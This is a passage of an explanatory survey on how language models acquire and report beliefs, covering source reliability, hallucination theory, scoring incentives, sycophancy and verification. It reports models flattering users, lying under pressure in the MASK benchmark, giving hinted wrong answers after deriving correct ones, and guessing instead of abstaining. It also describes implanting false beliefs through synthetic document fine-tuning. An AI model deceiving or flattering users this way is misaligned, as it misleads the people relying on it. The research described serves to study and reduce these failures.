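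Krestnikov withdrew three of the study's earlier claims. The first was that models reject false rules more strongly when the rules take longer to describe. Two experiments had seemed to show this, but the effect disappeared once Krestnikov added up all the wrong answers. The other two were that models actively prefer a simple false rule to the truth, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every size. The study now supports only the claim that small models trained on artificial mathematics modestly prefer the truth to random errors, and show no preference for it over most consistent errors.

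### How a model can learn which sources to rely on

The kind of document that makes a claim matters as well as the number of documents, because a model predicts each claim from the text around it, and that text often shows what kind of document it is. Suppose that half the pages on a subject are encyclopedia articles, which are right 90% of the time, and half are forum posts, which are right 30% of the time, so that the pages are right 60% of the time overall. A good predictor gives the right answer a probability of 90% in text that is clearly from an encyclopedia and 30% in text that is clearly from a forum post. If a question looks 80% likely to come from an encyclopedia and 20% likely to come from a forum post, the right answer gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

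Training may make a model absorb more from reliable sources, so that it relies on their claims later, even when it cannot see where they came from. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with made-up names for famous people. A statement might say that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers might reveal that xyz was a queen. Each statement began with one of two meaningless strings of letters, one marking statements that always agreed with the questions and answers and the other marking statements that never did.

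The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, without any questions or answers. Afterwards, the model answered questions about these names better when the statements about them had begun with the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant. It grew with model size and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. The effect appeared only when the real person's name came last, a dependence on word order also seen in the reversal curse.

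When the string correctly indicated whether a statement was reliable 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether the statement agreed with the other data. This rule is sensible on average, but it led the model to absorb the occasional false statement from the good source more than the occasional true one from the bad source.

When asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better on statements that began with a string it had never seen before than on those with the reliable string. This doesn't fit the simple explanation, and the researchers could not explain why it happened.

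*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger effect in a simpler task. The researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. The descriptions were attributed to two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which matched one publication or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

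| How often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 75%, the model followed the better source almost every time instead of dividing its answers three to one. That is the best policy for someone who can't tell which of the source's claims are wrong. But the test covered only recalling a description, and early attempts to have the model act on the descriptions were inconclusive.

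### Training with web addresses attached

Developers usually remove web addresses before training, so the model must infer the source from the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it.

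A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to match it. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they found gains at four model sizes and with three collections of web text.

The address also affected answers. On common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Factmonster, a trivia website. The model had learned the same information in all three cases but used it differently. Part of the gain may come from the trivia site's style, which resembles the test's, rather than from its accuracy.

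The method still worked when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes. They concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. So a label doesn't indicate that a site is accurate, and the model has to learn from the text what the site's documents have in common.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a related effect in experiments with junk data. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe it, putting a fixed string before useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them. Documents counted as useful if their subject came up often in the data, whether or not they were accurate.

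None of these methods can establish that a source is accurate, because the training data can show only that it agrees with other documents or helps predict them. If a misconception is common enough, sources that repeat it will look more reliable than sources that correct it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

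### A test of media literacy

A model may know which sources are reliable and still fail to use that knowledge. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this in *The SMeL Test* by giving models documents to read, much as a web search tool would. The documents concerned invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models could not answer from memory. A language model wrote the documents in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories, and each document had a web address that matched its supposed source.

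In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable, such as a story in which a character mentions an agency's budget. The models were told to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and, if they had no reliable source, to say they did not know. Every model gave the unreliable document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time.

Models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, such as when an encyclopedia gave a budget of $11 billion and a story gave $9.5 billion. They could apparently tell the sources apart, and all of them could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly. But they often repeated an unreliable source when they had no better one.

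Larger models in the same family did not consistently do better, but models that reason step by step did better, apparently because they wrote down a judgement of each source and could then act on it. But they sometimes warned against a document in their reasoning and still repeated its claim.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 real news articles with articles from unreliable sites on the same subjects and added a small contradiction to each pair. The models made more mistakes on these, possibly because the two articles in a pair were written in similar styles. The models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

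### Training false facts in deliberately

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, for example to see how it behaves when it thinks no one is testing it. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes the usual method, synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model generates a description of a world in which the false fact is true, then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and scripts. Some state the fact outright and others mention it in passing. A final edit removes any doubts and any reference to the truth. Researchers then train the target model on the documents.

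A vote among these documents fails because they look like thousands of separate sources but all come from one sentence, so they share the same errors.

Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 documents each, with a different false fact for each copy. Some of the false facts in their collection were plausible, such as a slightly wrong mass for the Higgs boson. Others were absurd, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Besides asking the models to repeat the fact, the researchers set tasks that depended on it, such as planning a trip to Canada's capital or estimating its elevation, and told the models that authoritative sources said the opposite.

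The trained models used the false facts in these tasks and held to them under pressure more often than a model that had only read them in its prompt. This behavior nearly meets the definition of a belief used here. Sutradhar and Roger also cite a 2025 comparison by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, in which training on synthetic documents was the only method that produced deep beliefs by several measures at once.

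The researchers looked for signs that the models internally represented the facts as false. They used a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. They were much rarer when a trained model processed the false fact it had learned, although that model still represented other false facts as false.

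Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid training a new model for each fact, so they trained one model on documents about many facts. Each document began with a special tag stating its fact. They tested the model by putting new false facts in the tag. Before this training, the model treated such a fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The trained model sometimes invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. But it abandoned the false fact under pressure more easily than models trained on a single fact.

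As with planted medical misinformation, none of this training noticeably changed the models' scores on general tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. However, the copies trained on a single fact became worse at telling real people and places from fictional ones. Absurd facts were harder to implant than plausible ones. The experiments used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and Sutradhar and Roger expect that implanting facts could be harder in more capable models, because these have stronger prior beliefs and may be better at detecting conflicts with them.

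## How post-training rewards guessing and agreement

A pretrained model with no good information on a question still assigns probabilities to possible answers. Post-training shapes whether it gives the most likely one, says it doesn't know, or agrees with what the user seems to think. The rewards developers use at this stage can favour guessing and agreement over accuracy.

### Why a pretrained model invents facts

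A model can invent facts even if every document it learned from is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If the training data never mention the date, 3 March looks as plausible as 9 June.

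The researchers made this precise by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test. Suppose that a classifier sees a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and has to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as this classifier if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They proved that

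err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_c is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text.

For people whose birthdays are missing from the data, the classifier can do little better than chance, so err_c is about 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small. If δ is small too, nearly all the birthdays the model states for these people will be false.

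### A floor set by facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the 2025 paper that appeared in *Nature*, extended it to models that answer questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

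err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In words, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model will state dates for these people about as often as text like its training data would, and nearly all those dates will be wrong.

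With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, a 20% share of one-off facts puts the floor on the error rate at about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, so the formula gives no floor above zero. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated method can keep its error rate to about s, so the floor can't be much higher than that.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that future questions come from the same source as the training questions. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way, and that the answers are random and unrelated to one another.

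The training text may include replies of "I don't know", which count as valid, but these do not remove the floor because a calibrated model abstains only as often as the text does. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would be very badly calibrated in this sense, with a δ of 0.9 if 10% of the training replies were abstentions. Pretraining discourages a large δ because the model could reduce its prediction error by rescaling its probabilities. The floor therefore applies to models that imitate their training text well, but developers can train a model to abstain more often than the text does.

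The theory explains errors that a model invents better than errors it copies from its training data. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the original framework defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain, so repeating a popular misconception from them would not count as a hallucination. The later version assumes that the training text is error-free, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real training data to raise the error rate further. They also note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

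Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain every fabrication either. Models have often made up references to books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in the data many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks an answer, but most tests give no credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the best strategy is always to guess.

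Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some made-up facts may score 5 or 6.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions in the ordinary way, then told the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

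| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary questions came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

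Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores on such tests, and that this keeps models guessing. The comparison shows that a model that guesses more can score higher on accuracy, but it doesn't measure how strongly test scores influence developers. The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If abstentions earn no more than wrong answers, training will favour guesses because some of them are right.

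### How much a wrong answer should cost

A penalty for errors can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, we set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

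L = t/(1 − t)

If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a confidence threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for a wrong answer. At 40% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so the model should abstain.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 40% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
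| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Many human exams have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests that developers already use, and stating the penalty in each question. The model could then guess in a quiz and decline to answer when an error would have serious consequences.

On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, every model's score was negative, worse than if it had never answered.

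The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On ordinary questions, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But the model's score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions.

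### What post-training does to calibration

Reinforcement learning can damage a model's calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 points after. In a talk on the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blames post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

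"Calibration" has two meanings here, so a loss of calibration is not always harmful. In the theory of hallucination, a calibrated model produces statements roughly as often as they appear in its training text. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure would not be calibrated in this sense, but it could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense of stating its confidence accurately.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's stated confidence less accurate. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Its calibration error on 100 very hard problems fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.56. The model had already been through post-training and was extremely overconfident at the start, so it had a lot of room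 to improve.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Wu and colleagues then looked for a reward that would make the model report its confidence accurately. They first stated a threshold t in each question and penalized a wrong answer by t/(1 − t), as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

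Their second method was to have the model state a confidence p with every answer. They imagined users with every possible threshold, each of whom ignores an answer if its confidence is below their threshold, and averaged the reward over all of them. The result was

reward = 2pc − p²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right expects 0.16 if it states 40%, but −0.09 if it states 90% and 0.07 if it states 10%. An honest model expects q², so it can still earn more by getting better at mathematics.

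The table shows results on the hard problems. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before this training | 29% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
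| Qwen3 4B, honest-confidence reward | 40% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy. After training, the small model's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, although GPT-5 solved many more problems. The comparison favours the small model, because the researchers trained it on mathematics with this reward and only asked the larger models to state their confidence.

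The model had trained only on mathematics, but part of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe this as comparable to leading models such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was close to Gemini's 0.45 but well above Grok's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10. The small model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it was still very overconfident.

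A third method used a separate network that learns during training to predict whether an answer will be right. It had the lowest calibration error on the hard mathematics problems, at 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67. Good calibration in one subject is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in another.

### What abstaining costs

Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that developers can train models to guess less. This counts against the stronger claim that accuracy tests will keep models guessing, but it is consistent with the statistical theory, which sets a minimum error rate only for models that imitate their training text. AA-Omniscience penalises errors, but it isn't clear whether this kind of scoring influenced how Google trained the model.

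Abstaining also withholds some right answers, and how many depends on how well a model can tell what it knows. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on SimpleQA instead of abstaining, it gave about 6 percentage points more right answers and 56 points more wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so its abstentions had withheld few right answers from users.

The two-answer check had a bigger downside for Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about 19 points of wrong answers but also 10 points of right ones, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right one did good.

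Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model that responds well to stated penalties may still misjudge whether to answer an ordinary question. Their scoring also leaves out useful replies between an answer and an abstention, such as a likely date with a warning to check it.

### How agreement earns a reward

Post-training can also produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much raters will like an answer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

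A common type of reward model gives each answer a score r, and predicts that raters will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that raters prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one 60% of the time, perhaps because they can't check the facts. The reward model learns to score the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher. A language model that simply maximised its reward would agree every time, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

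Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With a β of 0.1, a model that first gave the two answers equally often would end up agreeing about 98% of the time.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes how these assistants matched users' views, deferred to them on factual matters and copied their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

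In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

Raters are only one cause of this agreement. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, even before any training on human preferences. People often agree with each other in web text, so a model may learn some of this behaviour just by learning to predict that text.

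### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Recent studies do not show that more capable models agree with users less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations in favour of a user's position than against it. It also found that the first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, with no significant trend since 2024.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 conversations designed to invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved reassurance. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, so a developer can change this behaviour without retraining. But across all 500 conversations, the instruction also made seven of the models significantly more likely to fail to give deserved reassurance,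 and about half of the new failures were severe.

Tests that pressure models to change factual answers also give mixed results. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's o3 gave up correct answers under pressure 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that GPT-4.1 already tended strongly to accept claims before any pressure began, which left it little room to agree more. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't always mean the model is independent.

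*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems with wrong hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint on 8 of 100 problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 never did. But GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24 to 32% of the time on easier problems. It may have ignored the hints on the hard ones because it couldn't construct an argument for them.

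Pressure can come from sources other than the user. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context, such as other AI systems agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

Some of these changes in answer may be reasonable, since disagreement from several independent sources is evidence that you are wrong. But the answers were more stable when the model also knew related facts. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points for facts whose related facts were well known to the model, and by 28.8 points for more isolated ones. Giving the same answer 30 times therefore doesn't show that a model has a belief in the sense used here, which requires consistency across contexts.

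### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model that gives in to pressure may still have worked out the right answer. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) examined eight sycophantic failures by a frontier model, apparently the same eight as in the study of wrong hints. The model repeatedly derived the correct answer and noted that the hint was wrong, but gave the hinted answer anyway. On an accuracy test, these failures would look the same as an inability to do the mathematics.

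The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, separates these cases. A model first answers neutral questions to establish what it believes. It then faces pressure to say something else, such as an instruction to defend a company whose product it has described as unsafe. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and honest if it doesn't contradict that belief. The table shows the combinations when the true answer is A.

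| Belief under neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | Yes |
| A | B | Yes | No |
| B | B | No | Yes |
| B | A | No | No |

Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and that many leading models readily lied under pressure. They used a narrower meaning of honesty than the Dutch study described earlier, which tested whether models pointed out problems with a question. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not describe current ones.

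Developers can reward honesty without knowing the truth about a subject, because they only have to compare a model's statements with each other. For the same reason, rewarding honesty can't correct a false belief. Sutradhar and Roger trained models to believe that New York City is the capital of Canada, and by this definition those models would be honest whenever they said so.

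## Checking a model's beliefs against the world and against other models

A test against the world can correct a false belief, which a reward for honesty can't do. This is the main reply to "garbage in, garbage out", an old programming saying that bad data produce bad results. A capable system can test what it learned from its training data by running a program, verifying a proof, looking something up or comparing its answer with another system's. Such a check works only if it doesn't share the error it should catch.

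### Training on tasks with checkable results

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works like the reward training described earlier, except that a program marks each attempt right or wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checks. Software can compare mathematical answers, verify every step of a formal proof, run tests on a program, or check a fact against a database. In a game, the check is whether the model won or lost.

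A check of this kind can favour an answer that most of the training text contradicts. Suppose 70% of web pages say that every fourth year is a leap year, and 30% correctly add that 1900 was not one. A model that predicts this text well will write the wrong rule into 70% of its programs. If a test includes 1900, only the correct programs earn a reward. With a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty strength β of 0.5, the earlier formula for reward training multiplies the odds of the correct rule by e², or about 7.4. This raises its share from 30% to 76%. If the tests cover only 2023 and 2024, both rules pass and the wrong rule's share stays at 70%.

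In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It learned from wins and losses, which the rules of Go determine, so human players' mistaken beliefs could not enter its training.

However, the model must sometimes find the right answer by itself, or there is nothing to reward. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success only about 10% of the time. The method also needs a reliable checker. *RLPR* (2025) tries to extend it to other subjects by rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable. This removes the need for a checking program, but someone still has to supply the reference answer, and if that answer is wrong, the method would reward wrong reasoning.

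### Whether the gains carry over to other questions

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems and earned a reward when its final answer was right. Another answered ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored its replies. The table gives the copies' scores as percentages.

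| Test | Before this training | Mathematics with checked answers | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The mathematics problems included almost no programming, yet the first copy improved greatly at programming. It didn't improve on advanced science questions, which require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. A third copy, trained on checkable questions from many subjects, fell to 38.9% on the science questions, although the difference was only nine questions.

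The chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as the mathematics training did, without checking any answers. Most of the gains on checkable tasks appeared after only 1,000 prompts. Both results suggest that the training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. On open-ended requests, the reward model helped far more than the checker, but the scores reflect which replies another language model preferred, and those replies can still be wrong.

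Rewards for correct facts carry over less well than rewards for correct reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to trivia questions. The model's score rose by 27.1 points on new questions from the same trivia collection, but by only 1.5 points on SimpleQA. Part of the larger gain may come from wording answers in the expected form, because the score counted only exact matches and a second measure of recall rose by 9.9 points. This training can help a model retrieve facts it has already learned, but it can't supply facts, such as a person's birthday, that were never in the training data.

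Reasoning step by step can also help models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that it let models answer simple factual questions that they otherwise almost never got right. One reason is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to reach. The extra text also gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of its content. But the related facts must be true, and the researchers improved accuracy by favouring attempts with no fabricated intermediate facts.

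Researchers disagree on whether training for reasoning makes models fabricate more overall. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more false statements in the reasoning of models rewarded only for their final answers. A model can reach a correct answer through a false step, and rewarding the answer also reinforces that step. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models became less factual after training with only worked examples or only rewards, but more factual after training with both in sequence.

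There is more agreement about abstention. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), training a model on school mathematics made it more likely to invent software tools or use unsuitable ones, although the training involved no tools. Models seem to carry a habit of always answering into other tasks, along with their better reasoning.

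### What web search corrects and what it brings in

Search helps most when a model lacks a fact that someone has published. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The hardest questions included one about a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended and two about a government resolution whose text the models did not have. The models could not reconstruct these documents by reasoning, but a search might find them.

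Searching the web can make a model right much more often. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and that a version with web search answered 90%. This is close to the best case for search, because SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers could be confirmed on the web.

News is harder, because false claims may spread online before anyone corrects them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of their replies and gave no answer in 31%. A year later, when most of them could search the web, they repeated it in 35% and always answered. The share of replies rejecting the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. With search, the chatbots answered questions they would previously have declined, and slightly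 more than half of these additional answers were wrong.

Good sources don't remove every error either. Research cited by Manrique and colleagues found that commercial legal tools that retrieve documents before answering were still wrong 17 to 33% of the time. Retrieval can return the wrong document, or the model can misread the right one. In the media literacy test described earlier, models also often repeated claims from an unreliable document when they had no better one.

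Search can't independently check a model's misconception if it returns pages like the ones the model learned it from. Counting how many pages agree doesn't help much, since they may all have copied one source. Search helps most when it finds a different kind of evidence, such as the text of a law, the original data or a correction by someone who checked.

### Asking one model many times

An easier check is to ask the same model repeatedly and combine its answers. This averages out errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that all the attempts share. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 1,000 and three attempts give 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Their geometric mean, the usual average for estimates that differ by large factors, is 10,000, which is still ten times too high.

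Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error is of each kind. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2, and wrote each error as

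error = μ + c + u

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that all its attempts at one question share, and u is what differs between attempts. If attempts are otherwise independent, the average squared error of N combined answers is

μ² + A + B/N

where A is the variance of c across questions and B is the variance of u. More attempts shrink only the last term.

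In the typical model, A made up 90.6% of A + B, so 30 attempts carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent ones. Combining 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the errors on each question had been as likely to be too high as too low.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if their estimates were pulled towards about 2 million. A model with a moderate pull would estimate a quantity of 2 billion about eight times too low. This pattern explained only about 17% of the consistent error. Without it, the models still tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Faulty reference answers were not the main cause, because the researchers flagged only 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing those changed the shared error by about 5%.

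Discussion did not help much. The models first answered separately, then saw one another's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. Disagreement within a team fell by 93%, but the consistent error hardly changed, so the new agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Discussion can also produce misleading agreement on plain factual claims. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that it sometimes led groups of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters to agree confidently on a false one.

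Models can also make consistent errors on multiple-choice questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine such questions 1,200 times each, without the paragraphs that contained the answers. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Someone who judged the model's confidence by its consistency would have trusted those answers most.

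### How the two kinds of error change as models improve

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent things behave less coherently. He asked one group of scientists to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings were the opinions of a few people he knew, who may find it harder to see the purpose behind a clever creature's behaviour.

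Sohl-Dickstein was mainly concerned with goals. If very capable AI systems fail inconsistently, they are less likely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. Consistency also matters for mistaken beliefs, because repeated attempts can expose errors that vary between attempts but not errors that recur every time.

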